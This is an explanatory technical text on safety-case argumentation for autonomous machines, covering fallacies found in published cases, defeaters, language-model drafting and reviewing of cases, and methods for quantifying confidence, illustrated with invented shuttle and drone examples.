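Two of the researchers separately read each case, marked the passages where the reasoning seemed wrong and noted why. They then compared notes and agreed on a final list.

| Safety case | Part they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 9 pages of GSN diagrams | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Opalinus Clay | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
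| Whole airspace | 2 pages of GSN diagrams | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The list of faults for the Opalinus Clay case is shorter than reviewer A's because the two reviewers later agreed that one of the three passages was sound. Both found this case the most convincing. One criticism was that a panel of experts chose the scenarios, but the case doesn't list the ones the panel rejected or give the reasons.

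Of the 45 fallacies, 16 were premises that did not suit the claim they were meant to support, and ten were misleading or ambiguous wording. Five were distractions, five were omissions of key evidence, four were generalisations from too little evidence, and three were wrong conclusions. The last two were inferences that a whole was safe because its parts were.

The count of 29 faults in the vertical separation case overstates their variety, because 15 of them were the same inference repeated. Reviewer A marked the first few instances and ignored the rest, while reviewer B marked them all. If the repeated inference counts once, the case had 15 different faults.

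The two reviewers also often disagreed. Only eight of the 45 fallacies appeared on both lists. In the vertical separation case, each reviewer marked two passages as ambiguous, but not the same two.

This disagreement gives a rough idea of how many faults both reviewers missed. In the whole airspace case, reviewer B found four of the ten faults that reviewer A found, or 40%. If B also found 40% of the faults that A missed, then the eight faults B found were 40% of the total, and the case had about 20 faults, including about six that neither reviewer found. The true number could well be higher, because a fault that one careful reader misses is often hard for anyone to see.

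The sample is too small to estimate how common such faults are across the industry. Greenwell and colleagues found eight public cases and chose these three because outsiders could follow them. Two of the three were preliminary. The reviewers expected to find fallacies, were not experts in air traffic or nuclear waste, and made the final decisions themselves. They read only the diagrams in the air traffic cases, so some of the evidence they called missing may have been in the accompanying text. They judged the reasoning, so their counts do not show that any of the three systems was unsafe. The study better supports the conclusions that professional safety cases can contain basic errors and that one reviewer is not enough.

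### How a full diagram can hide an empty step

A recurring problem in the vertical separation case was evidence that did not bear on the claim directly above it. One claim was that there was "sufficient direct evidence" that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one of the four premises given for this claim was relevant. The other three stated that somebody had specified aspects of the training, which is no reason to think that the training works.

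The shuttle's engineers could make the same mistake about the supervisors in the control room. Suppose they claim that the supervisors' training is effective, and support this with four goals. The first three are that they have specified the syllabus, course length and instructors' qualifications. The fourth is that trained supervisors stopped the shuttle in time during trials. If the trials turn out to have used a slower shuttle, no evidence remains that the training works. But the diagram still looks three-quarters complete, because the other three goals have good evidence.

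A reviewer can check whether the premises support a claim by imagining that the claim is false and asking whether each premise could still be true. For example, a useless training course for shuttle supervisors can easily have a syllabus, a fixed length and qualified instructors, so these are weak evidence that the course works. Test results showing that trained supervisors stop the shuttle in time are stronger evidence, because a useless course is much less likely to produce them.

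### Thirty-three fallacies in eight groups

Greenwell and colleagues then wrote a list of fallacies for safety engineers with no training in logic. They started from five general lists of 32 to 107 entries each, removed the fallacies they thought unlikely to appear in a safety case, and merged those that were nearly the same.

| Group | Number | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 2 | The claim is one of its own premises, or a definition makes it trivially true |
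| Diversionary arguments | 2 | Irrelevant material distracts the reader from a weak claim |
| Fallacious appeals | 6 | The author offers an irrelevant authority, idea or comparison as evidence |
| Mathematical fallacies | 5 | The author misuses probability or statistics |
| Unsupported assertions | 3 | The claim has no evidence |
| Anecdotal arguments | 5 | The claim holds in some circumstances, and the author doesn't show that it holds in others |
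| Omission of key evidence | 5 | An otherwise complete argument lacks something it needs |
| Linguistic fallacies | 5 | Vague or ambiguous words lead the reader to an unjustified conclusion |

Greenwell and colleagues grouped the fallacies by type of argument, so a reviewer who sees a statistic can go straight to the mathematical fallacies without first knowing what is wrong. They assumed that safety cases contain no deliberate deception, so their list will be less useful when an author is hiding something. They planned controlled trials to test whether the list helps reviewers, but had not run them when they published it.

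### Seven faults that matter most for autonomous machines

The machines and figures in these examples are invented.

A premise can be true and well documented but irrelevant to the claim. An example is the argument that a delivery robot is safe around children because its maker holds a quality certificate, trains its staff every year and has won a design award. The repair is to replace all three premises with tests of how the robot behaves when children run in front of it.

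Someone who argues from ignorance treats a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. An example is the claim that a campus shuttle has no other hazards because nobody has reported any. Greenwell and colleagues accept such an argument if its author cites a thorough enough search. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, gives the example of a householder who concludes that there is no car in her garage because she looked inside and saw none. She can see the whole garage, but nobody can see every situation on a campus. The author of the shuttle's safety argument should therefore describe the search and claim only that it found no other hazards.

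Fallacious composition is concluding that a system is safe because each of its parts is safe, while ignoring how the parts affect each other. For example, an author might argue that a driverless tractor is safe because its camera, steering and brakes have each passed their safety tests. The author can repair this argument by adding a claim about how the parts interact and testing it, such as by checking that the tractor can stop within the camera's range while towing a full trailer. In the whole airspace case, the authors argued from the safety of each region without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to another in the next region. Both reviewers found both examples of this fallacy, and it was the only type on which they agreed completely.

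A sample is unrepresentative when the evidence comes from conditions unlike those in the claim. An example is the argument that a drone can land safely anywhere in the city because it has landed safely 2,000 times at the company's airfield. Another 2,000 landings at the airfield would not help. The developer should either test a fair selection of landing sites in the city or limit the claim to the airfield. Limiting the claim leaves a gap higher up the argument, which the developer should then fill, as with the shuttle's narrowed claim about pedestrians.

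Pseudo-precision means giving a figure more exactly than the data allow. For example, a safety argument might claim that a warehouse robot stops for 99.8667% of people because it stopped for 2,996 of the 3,000 in a trial. With four failures, the 95% interval runs from about 99.66% to 99.96%, so the later digits are meaningless, and they do harm by suggesting that somebody measured the risk very carefully. The repair is to report the interval and check that its lower end is still good enough.

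An author can also ignore counter-evidence. A developer writes, "The inspection drone avoids power lines, because it avoided them on all 400 flights in the final trial," but the developer's log shows that it hit one in an earlier trial. To fix the argument, the developer has to report the collision, explain its cause and show that a later change prevents it. The argument reads the same whether or not the collision happened, so a reviewer has to ask for the incident records to detect this fault.

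The last fault, which Greenwell and colleagues call oversimplification, is to rely on a model without showing that it matches the real system. An example is the argument that a mining truck will not roll over because it never did so in 10,000 hours of simulation. The developer should compare the simulated truck with the real one on the same slopes, both loaded and empty, and claim nothing about steeper slopes.

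### What formal logic can check

Some researchers want to write all or part of a safety argument in symbolic logic, so that software can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed making arguments more formal. Six claimed or implied that automatic checking would justify more confidence in the conclusions, but none had substantial evidence for this.

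Software can find a formal fallacy, which is a mistake in the form of an argument, such as "If the camera fails, the shuttle stops. The shuttle has stopped, so the camera has failed." The mistake is still visible if meaningless symbols replace the camera and the shuttle. An informal fallacy depends on what the words mean. In Graydon's example, a programmer enters two facts, that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, and the computer proves that Desert Bank is next to a river. The logic is correct, but "bank" has two meanings.

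The same thing could happen with the word "detected" in the shuttle's case. The camera team might use it to mean a person found in a single image, and the braking team to mean a person tracked for half a second. If both teams use the same symbol, a proof that the shuttle brakes for every detected person will pass the check, even though the shuttle doesn't brake for someone who appears in only one image.

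Graydon considered whether a proof checker could catch the seven kinds of fallacy that Greenwell and colleagues had found, and concluded that none was strictly formal. For instance, a checker will accept a rule saying that if someone has reviewed the code and the unit tests have passed, the software meets its deadlines. Only a person who knows about software timing can tell that this rule is false.

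Software can find more faults if people first encode some of the argument's meaning. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) propose a fixed vocabulary for claims about things such as systems, hazards and standards. The table lists three faults that software could then look for, and what people would still have to judge.

| Fault | What software could look for | What a person must judge |
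|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | A claim that appears among its own supports | Whether two differently worded claims mean the same thing |
| Fallacious composition | Safe parts, a safe whole and no claim about interactions | Whether the parts really do interact |
| Improper authority | A standard that a database lists for a different field | Whether the standard covers this hazard |

These prompts could help a tired reviewer, but an author can satisfy the composition check by adding a claim that the parts do not interact. In the shuttle, that claim would be false, because the distance at which the sensors must detect a person depends on the brakes.

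Rushby argues for formal logic because software could check the routine reasoning and leave experts more time for the rest. He has also used theorem provers that found subtle flaws in formal proofs. Graydon replies that experts must review the formal parts too, because a premise about a program's running time, for example, may rest on the false assumption that nothing interrupts the program. Symbols also exclude some readers who may need to understand the argument, such as many managers and mechanical engineers.

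Neither side has the data to settle this. Nobody knows how often human reviewers miss formal fallacies, and Greenwell and colleagues' two readers may have missed some. Graydon proposes experiments with volunteers to measure the errors found, the time taken and how well different readers understand the result. Until someone runs them, formal checking seems worth trying on long chains of deduction, but it targets a kind of error that the two readers did not find in their small survey of real cases.

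### Safety cases drafted by language models

Language models can work with ordinary wording, so they might help where proof checkers cannot. They could also save a lot of labour, since a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Judges*).

Odu, Belle and Wang (2025), in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, tested how well GPT-4o could write a safety case for the component of an open-source driving system that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models have long since overtaken it, so its scores are out of date, but the scoring method is still relevant. The researchers first wrote a safety case by hand, with 38 GSN elements. They then had GPT-4o draft the same case five times with only a short request and five times with detailed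 help, which included the argument pattern they had used, a worked example from another system and documents they had produced while writing their own version.

| Average similarity to the handwritten case (1 is identical) | With help | Without help |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.386 | 0.014 |
| BLEU, the overlap in short runs of words | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.82 | 0.212 |

The help clearly made the drafts more like the handwritten case, which is unsurprising because it contained much of that case's material. The researchers also asked whether a model could outperform human experts, but these scores cannot show that, because a draft with a better argument than the handwritten case would score lower for being different. Measures of shared wording also barely distinguish "the car stops in time" from "the car does not stop in time".

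The handwritten case was also a weak standard, though a draft that copied it exactly would have scored full marks. Two of the people who wrote it reviewed it, but Baidu's engineers did not. Odu and colleagues used the AMLAS stages on scope, requirements and deployment but left out those on data, training and verification. They also assumed that nobody had detected erroneous behaviour in the component, so they cited no log of it, which is close to arguing from ignorance.

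Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, found similar problems when they reviewed 14 works for NASA. Six tested whether a model could reproduce something a person had written. The examples were small, academic and older than the models, so the models could have seen them in training. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated that the tools work, and they expected models to struggle with unusual cases. Newer models may handle those cases much better, but similarity to a person's text would still be no better a test.

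Some of the faults in GPT-4o's drafts may have been in the links between claims. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compared two collections of its drafts with human-written cases. The study matched 99% and 75% of the human-written elements to elements in the drafts, but the links between matched elements agreed poorly, scoring 0.18 and 0.50 out of 1. A wrong link is serious because it can put good evidence under a claim it does not support.

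Both results should be treated with caution. The published formula sets no minimum similarity for a match, and the average similarity between the texts was only about 0.04 in one collection and 0.11 in the other. Many of the matched elements may therefore have had little in common, which would also lower the scores for links. The original drafts had no recorded links, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to add them.

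A newer approach makes the model search a company's own documents. Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, used it to draft 70 cybersecurity cases for a wildfire monitor. Of the 356 items of evidence in the drafts, 307 (86%) named a source document. The researchers state that this measures the evidence's traceability, not its correctness. The three irrelevant premises about flight-crew training could each have passed this check by naming a genuine document. The other 49 items are useful if they stay visibly unsupported, because they show the company gaps in its documentation.

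The researchers trained a second, smaller model to check whether each piece of text supports the claim above it. It was 88% accurate on records from an independent audit, but the test had at most 30 examples, too few to rule out a true accuracy near 70%.

Models can also review cases that people have written. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues tried four models from 2024 and 2025, and DeepSeek-R1 did best. The models found some real problems, but they also made things up and wrote comments too general to be useful. Viger (2025) reports in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* that engineers accepted about 32% of the objections a model suggested and added them to their cases. A mistaken objection mostly wastes time, so it is less harmful than a mistaken draft, which can create false confidence.

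A better test of a drafting model would use documents with known problems. An experimenter could include the log of the inspection drone's collision and remove all the evidence for one claim. A good draft would report the collision and leave the claim unsupported, rather than omit the collision and cite something plausible for the claim.

Even a model that passed could leave the engineers knowing less about their own system. Graydon and Lehman argue that the hard part of a safety case is the thinking, and that automation may tempt people to do less of it. The shuttle's engineers found their mistake about gentle slopes only because they had to write out why the shuttle can stop within 12 m on every permitted slope. If a model had written that explanation for them, they might have accepted it without doing the calculation.

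## Raising and resolving objections to the argument

Reviewers usually see a safety argument when it is nearly finished and its faults are expensive to fix. Its writers can start looking for faults much earlier, by recording every reason they can think of why part of it might be wrong. Each recorded reason is called a defeater and often begins with "unless". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a small drone: the battery has enough charge to complete the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated.

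### Objections to claims, steps and evidence

A rebutting defeater is a reason why a claim may be false. An undercutting defeater is a reason why an argument step may fail even if everything below it is true. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust an item of evidence. The shuttle's engineers raise one of each against their branch about pedestrians. As before, the details are invented.

| Kind | Target | Defeater |
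|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | C3, that the software registers nearly everyone at 12 m or more | Unless a hedge on the inside of a bend hides people until they are 6 m away |
| Undercutting | The step from 50,000 recorded encounters to C3's limit of 6 misses per 100,000 | Unless the same people appear in the recordings again and again |
| Undermining | The track test report | Unless the laser that measured the stopping distances had drifted since its last calibration |

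The undercutting defeater is the hardest to notice because an engineer who checked each claim below the step would find nothing wrong. The software may have registered everyone in the recordings, and those people may closely resemble the ones on the route, but the 3/n rule also assumes that the encounters are independent. If the recordings show 2,000 commuters 25 times each, the encounters are closer to 2,000 separate tests than to 50,000, and the upper bound could be as high as 150 misses per 100,000 encounters.

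### From a doubt to a decision

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set out a procedure for handling defeaters. Someone first attaches a doubt, the defeater, to part of the argument. It can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". The affected claim then counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim. An unsupported claim may still be true, since the shuttle may detect people very well even if the argument for C3 is bad.

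Next, somebody investigates. They either dismiss the doubt or sharpen it into a specific objection, with its own small argument and evidence.

The engineers ask the supplier how it chose the 50,000 encounters. The sampling record shows that the supplier's staff kept only one encounter per person. This refutes the undercutting defeater, so C3 stands as before. Another engineer could object that the record covers only nine of the 14 campuses. Bloomfield and colleagues allow defeaters of defeaters, but say each should raise a new concern rather than just repeat that the original claim is true.

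The engineers cannot settle the doubt about the laser, because it was last calibrated eleven months before the track tests and a technician has since repaired it. The maker gives a maximum drift of 2 cm a year. The longest stop in the tests measured 11.6 m, so even an error ten times that large would keep the stop under 12 m. The engineers accept this as a residual doubt and record their reasons. Bloomfield and colleagues permit this only if the engineers can justify the risk as tolerable, given its likelihood and impact. The engineers could not have accepted the doubt about repeated people this way, because it might have meant 25 times as many misses as C3 allows.

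The case is incomplete until the team has dealt with every doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the same method to advanced AI models, adds a way of ranking doubts so that a team can work on the most significant ones first. For the shuttle, the doubt about the hedge clearly ranks above the doubt about the laser.

### How one objection changes the design

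An engineer measures the bend and confirms that the hedge hides people until they are 6 m away. A shuttle travelling at 25 km/h would still be moving at about 21 km/h when it reached somebody standing there. Even if only one encounter in 1,000 happens at that spot, that makes 100 late detections per 100,000 encounters, and C3 allows 6.

Ground staff could cut the hedge, but the case would then depend on them doing so every summer. The engineers instead limit the shuttle to 15 km/h on the bend so that it can stop in 5 m. The bend is 60 m long, so the limit adds about six seconds to the journey.

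The argument also has to change. The software still can't detect anything through the hedge, so C3, which requires detection at 12 m, is false on the bend. The engineers rewrite the branch to compare the detection distance with the stopping distance on each stretch of road, and they survey the sight lines along the whole route as new evidence. They can then mark the defeater as addressed and keep it in the case as a comment, so that an engineer who later wants to speed up the timetable will see why the limit is there.

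At the design stage, all this takes a few days. If somebody had noticed the hedge after the university had published a timetable and the regulator had read the case, the engineers would have had to reopen an approved argument while under pressure to argue that the hedge didn't matter. The problem might also have gone unnoticed until an accident investigator raised it.

### Whether a resolved doubt earns extra confidence

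The engineers have now refuted the doubt about repeated people. Specialists disagree about whether this is a reason to believe C3 more strongly than before anyone raised the doubt.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, base confidence on Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that scientists could establish a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. In the resulting method, eliminative argumentation, engineers list the ways a claim could be wrong and try to rule them out one by one. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt", so engineers gain confidence as they eliminate doubts.

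BlackBerry QNX, which makes software for cars and other machines, uses this method. Its *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the company asks the engineer writing a case to argue that the system is unsafe. Because of confirmation bias, people tend to find evidence for whatever they set out to show, so this can help the engineer find evidence that the system is unsafe.

Bloomfield and colleagues hold that a refuted defeater leaves the argument as if nobody had raised it, because in Assurance 2.0 the positive argument must justify the claim by itself. They do allow eliminative reasoning as a step in the main argument, where the author states the exact opposite of a claim and refutes it. But ruling out every listed way the shuttle could be unsafe is enough only if the list is complete, so the author still needs the same difficult side-claim as for a list of hazards.

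Much of this disagreement comes from different starting points. An engineer who calculated the limit of 6 misses per 100,000 without considering repeated people had already assumed there were none. The sampling record makes that assumption reasonable but gives no reason to believe that the miss rate is lower than 6 per 100,000. An engineer who had trusted C3 only partly, to allow for unforeseen mistakes, now has a reason to trust it more.

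Extra confidence is therefore reasonable when a search could have found a serious fault and didn't. Refuting "unless the shuttle has no brakes" adds no confidence, because everyone already knew that it had brakes. For a regulator, Bloomfield and colleagues' rule is safer, because under it a developer can't strengthen a weak argument by refuting weak objections. A middle position is to weight each doubt by how credible it is. *Certus* (2025), which presents a language for writing numerical confidence assessments, allows for a doubt that is not very credible but can't be entirely ruled out.

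### Why counting resolved doubts misleads

Eliminative argumentation has a simple score, the number of doubts eliminated out of the number raised. Before the engineers dealt with the hedge, their score was one out of three, because they had refuted the doubt about repeated people but only accepted the one about the laser. Suppose a manager wants a better score and adds 17 easy doubts, such as whether the tyres are the right size. The engineers eliminate them all and the score rises to 18 out of 20, but the shuttle still can't detect people behind the hedge.

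Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, call this "defeater hacking", a term that also covers leaving out awkward defeaters or misclassifying them.

The score also penalises teams for finding new doubts. A team that has eliminated all three of its known doubts and then discovers two serious new ones drops from three out of three to three out of five, although its machine is no more dangerous than before. A regulator would learn more from a list of the unresolved doubts, with the most serious first.

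### Doubts found in published cases

For their 2025 taxonomy, Gohar and colleagues looked for the kinds of defeater that occur in real cases. They searched for papers from 2004 to 2024 that included a publicly available safety argument. Many contained part of a case but no defeaters, which left six safety arguments from ten papers, including the team's own work on small drones. Two researchers separately labelled each new type of defeater, and the team then merged the labels into seven categories. The examples below are all about drones.

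| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | The reasoning is faulty | The drone receives a signal on the ground, so it will receive one in the air |
| Contextual | Conditions in use differ from those assumed | The pilot miscalculates the length of the mission |
| Evidence validity | The data or tests are not good enough | The training data for a wind model left out the winds around tall buildings |
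| Requirements | A requirement is missing, wrong, ambiguous, outdated or inconsistent | The required interference detector is not sensitive enough |
| Structural | The design has a built-in weakness | The ground station has no backup transmitter |
| Adversarial | Somebody causes harm on purpose | An attacker jams the communications |
| Uncertainty | Something is unknown or random | Random turbulence prevents the drone from avoiding an obstacle |

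The paper does not give the number of defeaters in each category, so a team can't use it to decide which kinds to look for first. Counts from only six arguments would not mean much anyway. The categories also overlap, and the researchers have not yet tested them with users. The categories are still useful as a checklist, because they will remind a team that has thought only about broken parts to consider attackers and bad data. However, Gohar and colleagues warn that fixed categories may discourage people from thinking of anything unusual.

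Several of the examples are ways for the drone to fail, not flaws in an argument. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) cites Graydon's criticism that using "defeater" for hazards and failures blurs this difference, and that a general search for defeaters might not replace safety analysis. A proper hazard analysis should already include a jammed radio. If the analysis left it out, the more important defeater is that the analysis was incomplete, because it may have missed other hazards too.

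### What to write down

"Unless a hedge hides people" is enough for the engineers who walked the route, but not for someone who takes over the case five years later. The defeater card that Gohar and colleagues proposed in 2026 is a form for recording the rest. They drew up 16 criteria for good records from 46 papers and their own experience, then arranged the form around six questions:

- What part of the argument does the defeater affect, and how did someone discover it?
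- Why does it matter, and what does that judgement assume?
- Who raised it, and with what expertise or software?
- When does it arise?
- Where does it apply, in the system and in its surroundings?
- How is the team dealing with it, and what risk remains?

The card also has a version, a date and a status, such as open, mitigated or residual.

One example is a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight and combines radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft to avoid collisions. The safety argument relied on the sensors to compensate for each other's errors. The card describes how the software can switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore" when the sensors disagree, for instance because of radar clutter. In two of eight test flights, the drone took evasive action late. The listed remedy, to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, would help with glare but not with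 radar clutter. A reviewer can see this gap because the card lists the cause and the remedy on the same page.

There is little evidence that the cards work. The researchers applied them to this drone and to a circuit made of DNA, and published 12 more cards as examples. This shows that people can fill in the cards for very different systems. The researchers left user studies for later, so they haven't shown that teams who use the cards find or fix more faults. While writing the cards, they noticed that several defeaters in the literature amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". Having to write down when and where a defeater applies makes it hard to be that vague.

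### Doubts proposed by language models

Thinking of doubts is slow work, and researchers began trying language models for it in 2023. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 Turbo was proficient in the notation of eliminative argumentation. Finding good doubts was harder for the model. In *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues gave it nine fragments of real cases, eight about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN and one about air traffic control. Two assessors rated its suggestions from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

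| Average rating | No worked example | One worked example |
|---|---|---|
| No background on the system | 4.72 | 2.94 |
| Background on the system | 4.00 | 3.89 |

Even the best set-up produced doubts that were only moderately reasonable. Giving the model one example helped a lot when it had no background on the system and very little when it did, but nine fragments are too few to draw a conclusion from this difference.

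Viger and six colleagues ran a larger test in 2024, using 171 doubts that GPT-4 raised about the assurance cases for the CERN system and a car's adaptive cruise control. The developers of the two cases confirmed 25% of the doubts as reasonable or as pointing to real errors. If an engineer needed ten minutes to check each doubt, all 171 would take 28.5 hours, or about 40 minutes for each confirmed one. That is worth the time if one of them reveals a hidden hedge. But the 25% is a share of GPT-4's suggestions, so it does not show how many real faults the model missed.

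These models are now far out of date. The study by Rohlinger and colleagues appeared in 2026 but reuses GPT-4's suggestions from 2024, so it gives no hit rate for current models, which would probably do much better. It is most useful for showing that a hit rate depends heavily on who does the judging. Two safety experts marked each suggestion from 0 to 2, separately for the flaw, its location and the reason given. On the reasons in the cruise-control case, they gave the same mark for 42 of 75 suggestions (56%), about as often as chance would produce.

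Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program on suggestions the experts had mostly agreed about, then tested it on ones they had disagreed about. They report an average score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. But the program gave the top mark to 169 of the 184 flaws and reasons in the test. When the experts disagreed, one of them had usually given the top mark, so a program that gave it to everything would nearly always have matched one of them. Compared with either expert alone, the trained program scored between 0.43 and 0.69. A team should not yet let such a program decide which doubts to ignore.

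### Signs of a shallow search

A long list of doubts can still be shallow if nearly all of them are about broken parts. In the nine fragments that Shahandashti and colleagues used, the original authors had raised 20 doubts, of which 16 were rebutting, two undercutting and two undermining. People seem to find it easier to imagine a machine failing than to question their own reasoning. A team can look for gaps by marking every reasoning step and item of evidence that nobody has challenged. The full CERN case has 105 defeaters among its 509 nodes, about one for every four other nodes. This ratio shouldn't be a target, because anyone can add easy doubts, but a case of similar size with only five defeaters probably needs further review.

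Refuting every doubt without changing anything is also a bad sign. The shuttle's engineers had to alter a speed limit, rewrite several claims and survey the route because of one of the three objections. If 50 objections have led to no change, either the design was unusually good to begin with or people raised only doubts they could already answer.

Two people can also search for doubts separately and compare their lists. If the lists have few doubts in common, there are probably many more that neither person found.

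A more direct test is to put a known fault into a copy of the argument. The shuttle's engineers could restore their old mistake, allowing 25 km/h on the gentle slope, and give the copy to colleagues who don't know about the mistake. If none of them notices that the shuttle needs 12.2 m to stop, they have probably missed other faults of the same kind. The same test works for a language model, and it would measure what the 25% figure leaves out.

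## Calculating confidence, and why the numbers can mislead

The shuttle's engineers have dealt with their recorded doubts, but a regulator still has to decide how strongly to believe the result. "Fairly confident" could mean 60% to one reader and 95% to another. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use two historical examples to warn that both verbal and numerical estimates can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, although engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather.

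Most numerical methods work the same way. An analyst gives each item of evidence a number for how far to believe the claim it supports. For each step in the argument, the analyst then chooses a rule for combining the numbers below into a number for the claim above. Software applies these rules from the bottom of the argument to the top to calculate a confidence figure for the top claim.

Under claim C2, the shuttle fails to stop in time in at most 10 of every 100,000 encounters. Confidence of 0.9 in C2 means 90% belief that the shuttle stays within that limit, not a failure rate of one encounter in ten.

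### Three subclaims that must all hold

C2 rests on three subclaims: the software registers people in time, the brakes respond in time, and the shuttle then stops within 12 m. Suppose the engineers have 0.95 confidence in each subclaim and no doubt that together they establish C2.

Each of the three subclaims is held with 0.95 confidence. If they are independent, so that learning one was false would not change anyone's belief in the others, the confidence that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.857. Without that assumption, the worst case is that no two subclaims are ever false together. The three 5% doubts then add up to 15%, which leaves 0.85. A third rule is to average the three confidences, which gives 0.95.

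Now suppose an engineer discovers that the braking report describes a different vehicle, and confidence in that subclaim drops to 0.05.

| Rule | All three at 0.95 | One drops to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply, assuming independence | 0.857 | 0.045 |
| Add the doubts (worst case) | 0.85 | 0 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.65 |

The average of 0.65 can't be the probability that all three subclaims are true. That probability is at most 0.05, because they can all be true only if the braking claim is true. Averaging masks the low confidence in that claim, and adding more good subclaims would mask it further. With 19 subclaims at 0.95 and one at 0.05, the average is 0.905.

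An average can correctly give the confidence that a journey picked at random will be safe. Suppose the shuttle makes a third of its journeys by day, a third after dark and a third in rain, and the engineers are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 confident that it will complete a journey safely in each. Their confidence in a random journey is then 0.65. But the top claim covers journeys in all three conditions, so the average does not measure confidence in that claim.

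Analysts have reason to avoid multiplying confidence across subclaims, because the product shrinks as subclaims are added. Twenty independent subclaims at 0.95 give 0.36, and a hundred give 0.006. A careful author who divides a claim into many subclaims would therefore score worse than a careless one who leaves it whole. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying confidence or adding doubts, but no longer do so for general use, because confidence in the top claim always came out very low.

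### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. The analyst supplies a probability for each node with no incoming arrows. Every other node needs a table of probabilities, one for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The software then calculates a probability for any node and updates it when someone enters a new observation.

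Such a network can represent a shared cause, which the rules above can't. Suppose the engineers of the shuttle's door controller are 95% sure that its specification covers everything that can get caught in the door and, if it does, 95% sure that the program is right. If the specification omits something, such as thin bag straps, the program is wrong. Before testing, they are therefore about 90% sure (0.95 × 0.95) that the program is right.

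The program then passes its tests. If a correct program always passes and an incorrect one passes only 5% of the time, the pass raises confidence from 90% to 99.5%. But if the testers worked from the same specification, they forgot the straps too, and a program with that fault might pass 90% of the time. The same pass then raises confidence only to 95%. The network gives the lower figure because it has arrows from the specification to both the program and the tests.

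The tables grow quickly. A claim with eight true-or-false subclaims needs 256 rows. Diemert and Weber describe a shortcut by Hobbs and Lloyd, in which the analyst gives a probability for each item of evidence and a weight for each link. For each step, the analyst also chooses a form of either "and" or "or", then enters a figure for doubt that the subclaims do not explain.

Some methods save more work by copying the network's shape from the argument diagram. An assurance argument has no arrow from the specification to the tests, so the copied network would lack one too and would overstate confidence in the door controller. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want a person to draw each network, and only for steps whose subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways.

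### Dempster-Shafer theory

With a single probability, an analyst cannot distinguish evenly balanced evidence from no evidence, because both come out as 0.5. Dempster-Shafer theory lets the analyst leave some belief uncommitted. For each item of evidence, the analyst assigns three numbers that add up to 1: support for the claim, support against it, and the uncommitted remainder. The calculation then gives the top claim's belief, which is the support for it, and its plausibility, which is 1 minus the support against it.

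Suppose a set of tests gives 0.5 for a claim, 0.2 against and 0.3 uncommitted. The belief is 0.5 and the plausibility is 0.8. A fault tree for the same claim gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Writing F, A and U for the three numbers and 1 and 2 for the two items, Dempster's rule gives the combined support for the claim as

(F₁F₂ + F₁U₂ + U₁F₂) / (1 − F₁A₂ − A₁F₂).

The top line adds up the combinations in which at least one item supports the claim and neither opposes it, which comes to 0.66. The bottom line removes the 0.19 on which the two items contradict each other and rescales the rest. The combined support is 0.815, with 0.111 against and 0.074 uncommitted, so the two items together support the claim more strongly than either alone. That is reasonable if they are independent. If the fault tree used failure rates from the same tests, the analyst has counted the tests twice.

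Researchers have proposed many alternatives to Dempster's rule. Some methods use the rule only when several items of evidence support the same claim, and take a weighted average when the subclaims cover different hazards.

### Subjective logic

Subjective logic also divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability to assume when there is no evidence, often 0.5. An analyst can build an opinion from r good results and s bad ones:

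belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

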